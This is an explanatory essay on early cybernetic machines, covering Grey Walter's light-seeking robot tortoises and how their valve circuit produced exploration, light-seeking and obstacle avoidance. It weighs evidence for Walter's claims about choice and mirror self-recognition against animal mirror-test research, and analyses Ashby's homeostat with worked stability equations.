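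A wartime conversation with Kenneth Craik led Walter to model light-seeking. Craik was studying the aiming errors of air gunners and had visited Walter's laboratory in Bristol to run some complicated curves through its automatic analyser. The two men talked about goal-seeking missiles and about scanning, in which a sensor sweeps across a field until it picks something up. According to Boden, Craik also suggested that the brain's electrical rhythms might be a kind of scanning. In passages collected in Cybernetic Zoo's *M. speculatrix*, Walter later compared scanning to radar, which searches for a target until an echo returns. The scanner then stops and the gun or missile swings into position. He gave the tortoise an eye that worked the same way.

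### How Walter built the tortoise

Walter made the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in a back room of his house with his wife Vivian's help. Their dates are uncertain. A newspaper reported in December 1949 that Elmer was more than a year old, and Cybernetic Zoo's *1948* cites a company memo of 10 March 1948 that asks for the "tortoise female". But Walter's son, who discussed his father's work with him that spring, was certain that his father hadn't mentioned robots. Six more tortoises followed in 1951, with only small differences. Walter's own tortoise disappeared from view until 1995, according to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), and engineers then modelled two working replicas on it. The clearest account of how the machine worked is a set of typed notes from about 1960, which Holland prints in full.

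A tortoise had two rear wheels that rolled freely and a front wheel that both pulled and steered the machine, with a separate motor for each job. A photocell sat at the top of the steering column, in line with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel was pulling. A hood kept out light from the sides and from ordinary room lamps overhead. The steering motor turned the column in one direction only, through full circles.

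Walter explained in a reply to a reader why he drove the front wheel instead of the back wheels. If the only lamp is directly behind the machine, the eye detects it when the front wheel has swung most of the way round. A machine driven from the back would then circle away from the lamp with its eye pointing backwards, whereas a driven front wheel pulls the machine toward whatever the eye is facing.

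The electrical part consisted of two valves and two relays. A small voltage at one electrode of a valve, or vacuum tube, controls the current through it, so the valve can amplify a weak signal. In darkness, the first valve passed its full current, which kept Relay 1 on, while Relay 2 stayed off. Light on the photocell reduced this current. Moderate light reduced it too little to switch Relay 1 off, but the second valve amplified the change and switched Relay 2 on. Bright light also switched Relay 1 off, because it reduced the current further.

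Each relay powered the driving motor when on and the steering motor when off. Relay 2 delivered full power, while relay 1 delivered about half because its current passed through a resistor and a small headlamp. The motor speeds in the table follow from this wiring and agree with those in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter's (1953) appendix on the machine.

| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Pattern |
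|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | E, exploration |
| Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Stopped | P, positive phototropism |
| Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | N, negative phototropism |
| Contact or steep slope | Alternates | Alternates, opposite to Relay 1 | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | O, obstacle avoidance |

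The behavior in the last row depended on the shell, which hung from a rubber mount. A push from any side moved a metal stick against a ring and closed a switch. A slope also closed the switch, because the shell tilted under its own weight.

### The four patterns

When no light reached it, the tortoise followed pattern E. The front wheel pulled slowly forward while its direction turned steadily through the full circle, so the machine advanced in a series of loops. Walter thought this pattern so important that he named the species *Machina speculatrix* after it, and contrasted it with a typewriter or a computer, which does nothing until a person operates it. The electric dog, too, stopped in the dark. Pattern E makes the tortoise active, in the sense of the 1943 article, but it is not goal-directed by itself, because the looping is just two motors running and does not tend toward any state.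 It is useful because it brings the photocell into line with lamps that the machine would otherwise have missed.

In pattern P, moderate light entered the photocell, and Relay 2 cut off the steering motor and gave the driving motor full power. The front wheel stayed at the angle it had when the light arrived, so unless the lamp was straight ahead, the tortoise followed a curve that gradually turned the eye away from the lamp. Relay 2 then switched off and the eye began to turn again. It usually had to make nearly a whole rotation to find the lamp, but by then the body pointed closer to the right direction. Walter admitted that the process looked clumsy, but each correction left a smaller error than the one before.

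A faint light stopped the scanning only for a moment, because a capacitor between the two valves passed on sudden changes strongly and then let the signal fade. The tortoise moved a little toward the lamp in that moment, so its next glimpse came from slightly closer and lasted slightly longer. A second, direct connection between the valves passed on strong signals without fading, so the effect was steady close to the lamp. Walter compared this to the way living things adapt to faint stimuli but keep responding to intense ones.

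In pattern N, the light was bright enough to switch off Relay 1, and the steering motor started again at half speed while the driving motor continued at full speed. The tortoise veered away from the lamp in a smooth curve. Walter called the tortoise "moderate and restrained" because it sought the best light rather than the strongest.

He described P and N together as negative feedback, with the distance from the light as the error. This is not quite right, because the photocell responds to brightness, not distance. A lamp four times as powerful would turn the tortoise away at twice the distance. The wiring fixes a band of brightness, between the level that switches Relay 2 on and the level that switches Relay 1 off, within which the tortoise drives straight on. As with Watt's governor, no part of the machine stores that band as a target. Anyone who thinks a goal must be a stored value therefore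 has reason to doubt that the tortoise has one, even though its behaviour is a much richer case of goal-seeking than a thermostat's.

In pattern O, the shell's movement closed a switch that connected the output of the second valve to the input of the first. Any signal then went round in a circle, growing at each pass until the valves could amplify it no further. This turned the pair of valves from an amplifier into an oscillator, which switched the two relays back and forth about once a second. For roughly a third of each cycle the tortoise steered hard and pushed gently, and for the rest it pushed hard and steered gently. It kept butting and turning until the shell swung free.

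The tortoise's front wheel drove it and turned in only one direction, but the tortoise could back away because that wheel could swing right round and pull the other way. Popular accounts such as IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* describe this as reversing out of trouble.

No lamp, however bright, could attract the tortoise while its valves were oscillating, because no amplifier was available to pass on the photocell's signal. Walter called this pattern, O, "prepotent" over P and N. Light did shorten the oscillation cycle slightly, so the tortoise worked its way round an obstacle slowly in the dark and more hastily near a lamp. After the shell came free, the circuit completed one more oscillation before it responded to light again, which helped the machine get clear of the obstacle.

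So positive feedback here helped a negative feedback system reach its target, although positive feedback alone cannot hold a system to one. If the tortoise had kept steering toward the lamp, it would have stayed pressed against the obstacle.

Pattern O is also the best support the tortoise gives to Walter's hypothesis about connections. Touch closes one connection without adding a part, and the two valves that had been guiding the tortoise toward a lamp begin to do something entirely different. In terms of his table of seven states, the change is roughly from A driving B to each driving the other, and the behaviour begins to alternate. But the hypothesis was about brains, and while two valves can show that connections matter, they can't show that connections matter more than the number of cells in an organ with ten billion of them. Some of the tortoise's variety also came from its surroundings.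 If there were light objects on the floor between it and a lamp, it butted them aside on each trip, and sometimes it left them in what looked like a neat row against the wall. Nothing in the circuit was related to tidiness, and Walter used the case as a warning about how refined an effect simple reflexes can produce.

### From darkness to a lamp

In one of Walter's examples, a lamp is just bright enough to work Relay 2 from four feet away. A lamp's brightness falls with the square of the distance, so it is four times as bright at two feet and sixteen times as bright at one foot. Suppose a tortoise starts in the dark on the far side of the room, and a heavy box, low enough for the light to pass over it, stands about three feet from the lamp.

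At first the tortoise loops across the floor in pattern E. When a loop brings it to about four feet from the lamp, its eye sweeps past the light and Relay 2 switches on briefly. The tortoise darts forward a few inches, then scans again. On the next sweep the response lasts longer. After several of these starts, it moves fairly steadily toward the lamp in pattern P, occasionally turning its eye to correct its course.

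Then the shell hits the box, and the light no longer draws the tortoise forward, although it is now nearly twice as strong as it was at four feet. The tortoise pushes, turns and pushes again, moving along the side of the box until it reaches the corner and the shell swings free. After one last oscillation, the valves amplify the photocell's signal again. If the tortoise is facing the wrong way by then, it scans until the photocell detects the lamp.

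How close it gets depends on the brightness at which Relay 1 switches off. If that is *r* times the brightness needed to work Relay 2, the tortoise will turn aside at a distance of

4 / √*r* feet.

Walter gave no value for *r*. If it were 16, the tortoise would veer away when it was one foot from the lamp. It would lose the light, scan, find it and approach again. It would therefore circle the lamp at a distance until another light drew it away.

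Photographs provide some evidence that the real tortoises behaved like this. In late 1949 or early 1950, someone photographed Elmer and Elsie at Walter's house with candles on their backs, using exposures long enough to record each whole run as a streak of light. In one of the surviving pictures, which Holland examined, Elsie makes about five loops, moves straight for roughly the length of her body, loops twice more, and then makes a long straight run toward a lamp. The streak clearly shows E alternating with P.

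The other two patterns are harder to find in the photographs. In a picture of a tortoise getting past an obstacle, the streak goes back and forth four or five times before it continues to the candle. That fits pattern O, but Holland notes that the streak cannot show that the light had no influence during the forward movements. Another picture shows a tortoise circling a lamp at a distance. According to a caption that probably belongs to it, the brilliance of the light repelled the machine. Holland points out that P and E could have produced the same path without N if the tortoise just kept losing its aim. The picture would then show the tortoise failing to reach the lamp, not finding the best light. A BBC newsreel of the period is no better as evidence, because the obstacle response on one of the two tortoises was not working during filming.

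The case for N and O therefore rests mainly on the circuit. It is a good case because anyone who follows the wiring can work out how the machine must respond to a bright light or a bump when its parts are in order. The photographs don't establish how reliably Elmer and Elsie responded this way.

### One eye or two

Walter could have used two photocells, as Hammond and Miessner did. He remarked in his appendix that two photocells would make the tortoise a better "self-directing missile" but a worse animal.

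Two cells make a better missile than one because they indicate which way to turn. If the lamp drifts to the right, the right cell receives more light, and the machine can turn right at once. A single cell detects only that the lamp has gone, so the tortoise has to swing its eye round, always in the same direction, until the light reappears. This takes nearly a full rotation even if the error was small. Biologists of Loeb's time had argued over a similar case. The single-celled *Euglena* swims toward light in a spiral and always turns toward the same side of its body. Jennings and Mast classed this as trial and error, while Loeb's supporters maintained that it was the same forced turning seen in other animals, occurring in a lopsided body.

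Someone must first point a machine with two fixed cells roughly at its target. It does not turn when no light is in view, and it cannot detect a lamp behind it. Walter's single rotating eye scans the whole horizon and moves the machine around the room as it turns. This is what he meant by saying that the tortoise could "speculate" and that a two-eyed version could not.

The two designs also behave differently when there are two lamps. Walter wrote that Wiener's light-seeking machine, the moth, would trundle between two targets and miss both, much as Loeb's theory predicts for an animal that balances the light on its two sides. The tortoise went first to one lamp and then to the other, which Walter emphasised as a form of choice. Loeb had treated going to one house, rather than to a point between two, as the mark of a traveller finding his way. Whether or not one accepts Walter's claim, the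 tortoise undermines that comparison, because it does the same with one rotating photocell. The two-lamp test distinguishes scanning from balancing, but it doesn't show whether a creature has a mind, since a creature with a mind could presumably use either method.

Walter did not think his scanning method was especially lifelike. In a 1960 letter he called it "rather monotonous" and suggested that an eye that turned at random might come closer to how real animals move.

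### Brooks's layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to control a robot with several goals and several sensors. He built the control system in layers, each of which adds a further kind of competence. A higher layer can take over from a lower one by suppressing its output, but the lower layer keeps running. Brooks proposed eight levels. At the lowest level the robot only avoids contact with objects, at the second it wanders aimlessly, and at the third it explores. The top levels involve making plans and reasoning about how objects behave. This scheme became known as the subsumption architecture.

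Boden considers Walter's account of the tortoise equivalent to Brooks's approach, and Holland calls the tortoises the first behaviour-based robots. The two are certainly similar. Walter explained how a tortoise gets past an obstacle to a lamp by listing four simple patterns of behaviour and saying which override which. He did not suppose that the machine had a map of the room or a plan for crossing it, and the lower levels of Brooks's robot needed neither.

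The tortoise's machinery is less like Brooks's. Brooks used separate modules that work in parallel, so when one layer suppresses another, both produce outputs and one overrides the other. The tortoise used the same two valves for everything. Touch turned them into an oscillator, which temporarily removed the circuit that would have produced a command to approach the lamp, so there was no such command to override. The tortoise also gave avoiding obstacles priority over seeking light, whereas Brooks's scheme makes avoiding contact the lowest level, which higher levels can suppress.

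A spectator might say that both robots deal with the obstacle first and then go back to what they were doing. In Brooks's robot, the second half could be literally true, since a module can go on working while another one has control. The tortoise had no such module running in the background, and it went back to the lamp only because the lamp was still shining when its valves became an amplifier again.

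## Did the tortoise choose, feed itself or recognise itself?

Walter wanted his model to act like an animal rather than look like one. In *The Living Brain* (1953), he listed thirteen attributes it should have to some degree. Holland points out that six belong to CORA, Walter's separate learning circuit: memory, forgetting, learning, foresight, the linking of ideas and the recognition of forms. Walter wanted the two-valve tortoise to have the other seven: exploration, curiosity, goal-seeking, self-regulation, escape from dilemmas, simple adjustment to other creatures and free will, by which he meant only unpredictability.

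The terms "exploration" and "goal-seeking" plainly fit the tortoise, which looped around in the dark and approached lamps. Curiosity is more doubtful, because a curious animal pays more attention to what is new. The tortoise kept no record of where it had been, so it searched a familiar room exactly as it searched a strange one. Walter treated the list loosely and often added to it. The thirteen do not include self-recognition, perhaps his boldest claim for the machine.

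The evidence for Walter's bolder claims consists of the circuit, the candle-lit photographs from his house and a typed manuscript called "Accomplishments of an Artefact". The manuscript dates from 1953 or later and probably accompanied a display. It contains what seem to be captions for several of the surviving photographs. Holland cannot be sure that Walter wrote it, but thinks Walter must at least have approved it.

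### Two equal lamps

In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry ass stands exactly midway between two identical bundles of hay. If only the strength of their attraction moves it, it has no more reason to go one way than the other, so it starves. In the manuscript, the scholastic definition of free will is the ability to escape this dilemma, and by that definition the tortoise appeared to have free will.

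The tortoise escaped because its rotating photocell reached one lamp before the other, even when the lamps were equal and equally far away. Scanning turned their difference in position into a difference in time. When the photocell detected a lamp, the scan stopped and the tortoise drove off. Walter added that the tortoise would not always go to the lamp it detected first, because its course also depended on the angle of the front wheel at that moment. But it would go to one of them, and if that lamp became too bright at close range, it would leave for the other.

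The direction of the scan strongly affects which of two lamps the photocell reaches first. Elsie's photocell turned anticlockwise, according to *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a page on the Cybernetic Zoo website. If one lamp stood 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 30 degrees to the right, the photocell would reach the left lamp first only if it started in the 60 degrees between them. With a random starting angle, and ignoring the tortoise's movement during the scan, it would therefore reach the right lamp first five times out of six. Elmer's photocell turned clockwise, so it would usually have reached the left lamp first.

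Someone who knew the angle of the photocell could have worked out which lamp the tortoise would go to first. The tortoise was therefore unpredictable only to people who lacked the relevant facts, and Walter called the system "quite simple and deterministic mechanically".

Choosing also usually involves comparing the options. The photocell faced one way at a time, and the tortoise set off for the first lamp before the second had any effect on the circuit. It would have done so even if the second lamp had been closer to the brightness at which it drove steadily forward. It could later abandon a lamp that was too bright, which is a kind of selection, but it kept no record of that lamp to compare with the next.

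Walter concluded that choice requires no "mysterious power", only "an ability to change a point of view". He was right that a deterministic machine need not get stuck between equal attractions. But a coin toss would also let Buridan's ass choose between two equal piles of hay, so getting unstuck is poor evidence of a will. Walter left open whether this sort of choice is connected to human decisions.

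In the photograph of the experiment, Elsie starts midway between two candles and goes to the left one in short runs, with scanning in between. It then makes a long, slightly curved run to the right one. Holland could find no light that would have drawn it along the second half of that run. It is also unclear why Elsie left the first candle. Walter attributed this to excessive brightness, but Holland says that in two other photographs a candle should have been too dim to repel the tortoise. The photograph does show that Elsie did not stay in the middle, but a single trial cannot show how much its path varied across trials.

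### A battery that runs down

The names Elmer and Elsie came from "electromechanical robots, light-sensitive with internal and external stability". Walter used "internal stability" to mean that the tortoise would keep its own battery charged. He relied on a quirk of the circuit, in which the valves amplified less as the battery ran down. A lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise therefore stopped repelling it when its battery was low.

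Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery would approach the hutch but turn away when the light became too bright. Once its battery was low enough, the tortoise would drive into the hutch and right up to the lamp, and the charger would disable its movement. When the battery was full, the charger released the tortoise, and the lamp repelled it again.

No part of the tortoise measured its charge, just as no part of Watt's governor records the engine's speed. A weak battery directly changed how the tortoise responded to light. If the whole cycle had worked, the tortoise would have tended to restore its own power supply. That would have counted as goal-directed behaviour, even without a gauge or anything like a feeling of hunger.

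The scheme had a drawback, because the tortoise used the same valves to find a lamp as to avoid one. Suppose a fully charged tortoise responds to a lamp from four feet away and turns aside at one foot. If a weak battery means that each response needs four times as much light, both distances are halved. The tortoise can now get within six inches of the lamp, but it has to come within two feet to detect it, so it would be worst at finding the hutch when it most needed to recharge.

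Walter knew the arrangement was unreliable. He wrote that most of the creatures, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside" after using up their energy searching for light or struggling with obstacles and each other. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever succeeded. Two photographs show Elsie finding its way into the hutch, but their caption describes this only as "simple goal-seeking". A BBC newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch while the commentator says that it runs home when its batteries begin to fail. Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to produce the straight path. The lamp later set the original hutch on fire, and Walter replaced it with one that had a lamp but never a charger.

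The surviving evidence therefore supports the claim that the tortoises entered the hutch, but not that they regulated themselves. Popular accounts such as Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* nevertheless describe the tortoises as recharging themselves.

### The mirror dance

Walter put a small headlamp on the tortoise to show when the steering motor was running. He explained in his appendix that the relay that responded to moderate light also short-circuited this lamp, so the lamp was on while the tortoise scanned and off while it approached a light.

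In front of a mirror, this wiring formed a loop. When the headlamp's reflection reached the photocell, the relay switched off the headlamp and drove the tortoise forward. Without the reflection, the relay opened again and the headlamp came back on. Walter wrote that the tortoise lingered before the mirror "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". In a 1954 talk quoted in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he admitted that the behaviour had surprised the tortoise's builders, although they ought to have been able to predict it.

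In *Scientific American* in 1950, Walter argued that the tortoise's dance before its own reflection was so specific that, if it were an animal, "a biologist would be justified" in crediting it with self-recognition. In *The Living Brain* he said more cautiously that people might accept such behaviour in an animal as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness". But he also called the machine superior in this respect to many quite high animals, which treat their reflection as another animal. According to the manuscript, one could "formally" treat the dance as a sign of self-recognition because it occurred "always and only" when the tortoise responded to its own reflection.

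One can read this as a claim about the tortoise or as a warning to biologists that a test for self-recognition may be too easy if a loop of lamp, mirror and relay passes it. Walter's phrases "formally" and "on a purely empirical basis" fit either reading, though his comparison with animals suggests that he enjoyed the claim about the tortoise.

The mirror dance may not have happened as Walter described it. The photograph he used to illustrate it shows Elsie, with a candle on its back, moving beside a mirror. Holland points out that the candle and its reflection were by far the brightest lights in view, and that the candle, unlike the headlamp, stayed lit whatever the tortoise did. The path in the photograph is a regular zigzag, whereas the drawing in *Scientific American* shows an irregular tangle. Holland thinks the zigzag probably shows Elsie approaching the candle's reflection, bumping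 into the mirror, backing off and approaching again. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* adds that the flattened, bright parts of the trace look like collisions.

Another caption in the manuscript supports this reading. It describes Elsie detecting the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen and "chasing its tail" for some time, so the reflected candle was evidently bright enough to attract it. A long-exposure photograph taken in a dark room, without the candle, would have been better evidence, because a flickering headlamp would have left a broken line.

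Replicas have not settled the question of the mirror behaviour. Between May and July 1995, engineers in Bristol built two, named Ninja and Amy, with help from Bunny Warren, the technician who had designed the 1951 tortoises. They used many original parts but fitted modern motors, because the old ones needed constant skilled maintenance. The University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive* expresses confidence that the replicas accurately reproduce the original behaviour. But *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* describes a 2009 visit to the Bristol laboratory, where staff said they had been unable to reproduce the mirror behaviour satisfactorily.

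That remark is second-hand and gives no details of what anyone tried. The engineers also copied a 1951 tortoise, which had different motors and a different shell from Elmer and Elsie. The flicker follows so directly from the wiring that some version of it very likely occurred. There is much less reason to believe in a distinctive dance that appeared every time and in no other situation.

### When two tortoises met

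If the dance occurred exactly as Walter said, two tortoises facing each other are a useful comparison, because each detects a light that behaves much like its own but belongs to another machine. Walter wrote that they affected each other in a "similar but again distinctive manner", with a mutual oscillation that ended in "a stately retreat".

A simplified model makes the similarity and the difference clearer. Write 1 for a lit headlamp and 0 for a dark one, and suppose that the photocell always faces the light. In front of a mirror, each response reverses the tortoise's own lamp:

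next lamp = 1 − present lamp.

The lamp goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and can never settle. With two tortoises, A and B, each lamp depends on the other:

next A = 1 − present B, and next B = 1 − present A.

If both lamps start lit and tortoises A and B respond equally fast, both lamps go out, come back on and keep flickering together. Each tortoise then receives the same signals it would get from a mirror. But if A responds slightly sooner, its lamp goes out before B can react to it. B's lamp then stays lit while A's stays dark, and A can drive toward B without either lamp flickering.

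So the circuit can respond differently to itself and to another tortoise, although nothing in it represents either one. The difference comes from the number of switches in the loop, and it disappears when the two tortoises are in step. The real machines also moved, turned their photocells and bumped into each other, so their behaviour would have been messier.

The surviving accounts do not establish how different the tortoise's dance at a mirror looked from its dance with another tortoise. Boden describes both as one "mechanical minuet", in which the tortoise approaches the light, touches the mirror or its mate, moves away and comes back. Nahum, in *Tortoises and Turing*, recalls a pair at the Science Museum in 1951 that seemed to dance together clumsily, though they were rather unresponsive on the day Alan Turing visited. The photograph of Elmer and Elsie meeting does not settle the question,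 because both carried candles.

A second comparison comes from the fire-screen, which reflected a candle on Elsie's back. That reflection was as much Elsie's own as the headlamp's would have been, but the candle did not go out when Elsie responded, and Elsie pursued the reflection like any other light. Conversely, an experimenter could remove the mirror and wire a separate lamp to go out whenever the tortoise began to approach it. The photocell would receive the same on-and-off signal, and the tortoise would flicker and jig at a lamp that wasn't its reflection. A light that goes out when the tortoise reacts to it produces the dance. A response that occurs only to one's own reflection therefore doesn't require a representation of oneself.

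### The mark test

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup devised a more demanding test. *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026) describes how Gallup kept four wild-born chimpanzees in separate cages and gave them ten days to get used to a mirror. He then anaesthetised them and put odourless, non-irritating red dye above one eyebrow and behind one ear, where they could see it only in the mirror. When they recovered, they paid attention to the marks. In *Chimpanzees* (1970), Gallup called this the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a non-human animal. He also reported that monkeys did not appear to be able to recognise themselves in a mirror. According to *Wild recognition*, a 2025 paper on baboons, the child psychologist Amsterdam devised the mark test independently.

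The tortoise would fail the mirror test. It reacted toward the mirror, whereas the chimpanzees used what they saw in the mirror to find a place on their own bodies. Paint on the tortoise's shell would have affected its behaviour only if it changed the light reaching the photocell. The chimpanzees were also responding to a mark they had never had before, so their response is hard to attribute to a ready-made reflex triggered by the reflection.

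Even so, researchers disagree about what passing the mirror test shows. In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025), Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary contrast two explanations. An animal may have a mental image of itself and recognise that image in the mirror, or it may notice that the movements in the mirror match its own. The psychologist Alain Morin argued that the classic experiments had not ruled out the second explanation, and in 2022 he still saw no conclusive evidence, even from chimpanzees, that animals are aware of their own inner states.

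Walter's manuscript had suggested that self-recognition may depend on perceiving one's effect on the environment, which is close to the matching explanation. To match movements, an animal needs information about its own movements and the image's, and it has to detect that they agree. The tortoise changed the light it received, but nothing in its circuit registered that it had caused the change.

Failure in the mirror test is also hard to interpret, because an animal that ignores a mark may recognise itself but have no interest in the mark. Kohda and colleagues tested the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. When they put a brown mark resembling a parasite on the throat, 37 of 38 fish scraped it after seeing it in a mirror. None of the ten fish with blue or green marks did. Gorillas may fail because they usually avoid looking at each other's faces. Even in species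 known for passing, such as great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass, according to Kohda and colleagues.

The researchers tried to exclude matching by using photographs, which don't move. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that fish that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers alike. After passing the mirror test, they were much less aggressive toward their own picture. Familiarity with the face could explain that change, but it doesn't explain why fish with mirror experience scraped their own throats when they saw a brown mark on the throat in their own picture, and not when it was on a stranger's.

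Kohda and colleagues conclude that the fish have a mental image of their own faces and therefore "private self-awareness". The photographs are good evidence for the mental image, but private self-awareness, in the definition they take from Morin, includes awareness of one's emotions, goals and motives. A fish could connect a remembered face with its own body without being aware of any of these. In 2020, Gallup and James Anderson still held that only chimpanzees, and to some degree orangutans, had conclusively shown self-recognition.

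## Ashby's homeostat: changing one's own wiring until stable

Walter built all the tortoise's patterns of behaviour into its circuit. If someone had miswired it so that every lamp turned it away, it would have kept turning away until its battery ran down. Ashby wanted to know how a machine could recover from such a fault without anyone finding the wrong wire. He built the homeostat, whose connections changed at random whenever one of its needles swung too far from the centre. The connections stopped changing once the needles stayed near the centre.

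### The kitten and the fire

Ashby's *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) describes two facts about the nervous system that seem to conflict. There is much evidence that it is determinate, meaning that its present state fixes what it does next, and much evidence that it reorganises itself, which changes how an animal behaves. Some people thought that no machine could do both.

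In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the example of a cat learning how to behave around a fire. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it like a mouse or walk almost into it. A grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer when the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal. Ashby asked what changes in an animal when it learns, and why the change is usually for the better. He refused to say that the brain changes because the new behaviour will be useful later, since that usefulness was what he was trying to explain.

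He therefore needed a definition of "better" that did not mention purposes. Every species has quantities that must stay within limits for the animal to live, and Ashby called these its essential variables. Human blood, for example, should contain between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent glucose. If a man's systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one does not affect his survival. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. The cat's behaviour is adaptive because it keeps its skin temperature within limits, unlike the kitten's.

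Ashby also applied the definition to houses and cars, since roofs and brakes protect people's skin and bones. But he asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He had no real answer, except that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. The definition tests whether behaviour helps to keep an animal alive, but people want many other things.

Ashby used what he called step-functions to explain how behaviour could change. A step-function is a quantity that stays constant for a while and then jumps to a new value. The resistance of an electrical fuse, for example, stays low until the current reaches a certain strength and then becomes very high. Ashby called the condition that triggers the jump a critical state.

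Suppose a step-function jumps whenever an essential variable gets close to its limit, and each jump changes how the whole system behaves. If the new behaviour also drives the variable toward its limit, the step-function jumps again. The jumps end only when the system happens on behaviour that keeps the variable within its limits, so the system does not have to recognise a good arrangement. Ashby named this property ultrastability and compared it to natural selection.

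Ashby thought a person's knowledge of being aware was more certain than any other knowledge. He still left consciousness out of the theory, because he believed science can deal only with what one person can demonstrate to another, and nobody knew how to demonstrate an experience. He also argued that learning does not depend on consciousness. A cyclist who wants to go left must first turn the front wheel to the right, and many cyclists do so hundreds of times without noticing. As with Wiener's pencil, though, the unconscious step occurs in a person who is otherwise conscious, so the example does not settle whether machines are conscious.

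### Four units and their switches

According to the British Library (2016), Ashby's notebooks run to 25 volumes and 7,189 pages, and their first entry on the homeostat dates from 19 November 1946. The homeostat's first successful test came sixteen months later.

Each of the machine's four units had a magnet on a pivot, and a needle showed how far the magnet had turned. The magnet also moved a wire through a small trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends made the voltage rise steadily along the trough, so the voltage the wire picked up depended on the magnet's position. A valve converted this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current's direction depended on which way the magnet had turned.

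Each unit sent its current to the other three and back to itself, so four coils acted on each magnet, which turned according to the sum of their effects. Before reaching a coil, each current passed through a switch that could reverse it and an adjustable resistance that set its strength. The four units had 16 such connections, each with its own direction and strength.

With some settings, pushing one needle made all four move and then settle back at the centre. With others, each movement strengthened the next until the needles reached their limits. If Ashby set the connections by hand, an unstable setting stayed unstable.

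He therefore gave each unit a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, and let it control some of the connections. Each position supplied a different connection, with values Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet was about 45 degrees from the centre, its current became strong enough to close a relay. The uniselector then moved one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

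The homeostat fits the theory closely. The needles' positions serve as essential variables, the uniselector settings are step-functions, and the critical states lie at about 45 degrees. But the machine did not need to keep its needles near the centre to survive. Ashby chose that limit, so calling it the homeostat's own standard requires further argument.

The machine also resolves the puzzle of 1947. The four needles behave in one regular way and then in another, and the change looks spontaneous to an observer who sees only the needles. But the positions of the needles and the four uniselectors together determine what happens next, so an observer who sees all eight can in principle predict everything.

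The homeostat has two feedback loops. In the first, the currents in the coils provide negative feedback when the setting is good. The second loop, through the uniselectors, is cruder. A uniselector steps if a needle is out of range, regardless of which side it is on or how far it has gone, and the new setting may be worse than the old one.

### Two units on paper

If the water resists the magnets strongly, a simple equation describes the machine. Each needle's speed is a weighted sum of the positions of all the needles, where the weights are the directions and strengths of the connections. For two units with positions *x*₁ and *x*₂, suppose that

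speed of *x*₁ = −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂
speed of *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂.

The −1 in each line means that each unit opposes its own displacement. The 2 means that each unit also pushes the other in the direction of that displacement, twice as strongly.

If both needles start one degree to the right of centre, each moves further right at a speed of −1 + 2 = 1 degree per unit of time. The speed stays equal to the displacement, so the displacement grows exponentially, as *eᵗ*, and reaches 45 degrees after about 3.8 units of time. Each needle would have returned to the centre on its own, so the instability comes from the way the two are connected.

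At 45 degrees the uniselectors start to step. Suppose that a step changes the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 from 2 to −2:

speed of *x*₁ = −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂
speed of *x*₂ = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂.

To find out what happens, take *x*₁² + *x*₂², which is zero only when both needles are at the centre. Its rate of change is

2*x*₁(−*x*₁ + 2*x*₂) + 2*x*₂(−2*x*₁ − *x*₂) = −2(*x*₁² + *x*₂²).

The terms that contain both positions cancel, so the total always shrinks. Wherever the needles start, they cross the centre in smaller and smaller swings until they settle.

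When each unit opposes itself with a weight of −1, the pair settles if the product of the two cross-connections is less than 1 and runs away if it is more than 1. The step changed the product from 4 to −4. Reversing the other connection instead would have worked equally well, but reversing both would have left the product at 4 and the pair unstable.

The same example shows why the uniselectors had to pause between steps. When the uniselector reaches the good setting, both needles are at 45 degrees, and unit 1's is still moving outward. It goes to about 48 degrees before turning back and is out of range for about a third of a unit of time. If the uniselector stepped again during that time, it would discard a setting that works. Ashby also noted that a system that waits too long on a bad setting may suffer serious damage.

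The simple equation leaves out the magnets' momentum. In the fuller version, the weighted sum gives a needle's acceleration, and the water's drag subtracts an amount proportional to the needle's speed. With the weights above and a drag factor of 1, even the setting with −2 is unstable, because the needles overshoot further each time. They settle only if the drag factor is greater than 2. This is the same fault that makes a machine oversteer toward a light.

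### Reversed connections

Ashby's simplest experiment used one unit, which fed its current back to itself through a uniselector. When he pushed the needle aside, it returned. He then reversed the connection, so that the current drove the needle outward until the uniselector moved one step and the needle came back. When he reversed the connection again, the uniselector went through three unstable settings before reaching a stable fourth.

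In a test with two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to a uniselector. When he reversed the connection under his control, the needles moved away from center until the uniselector reversed the other connection. This worked because Ashby's reversal had changed the sign of the product, and the second reversal changed it back.

He also tried a disturbance he had thought of only after building the machine. With three units running stably, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the uniselectors stepped until they reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new setting depended on it.

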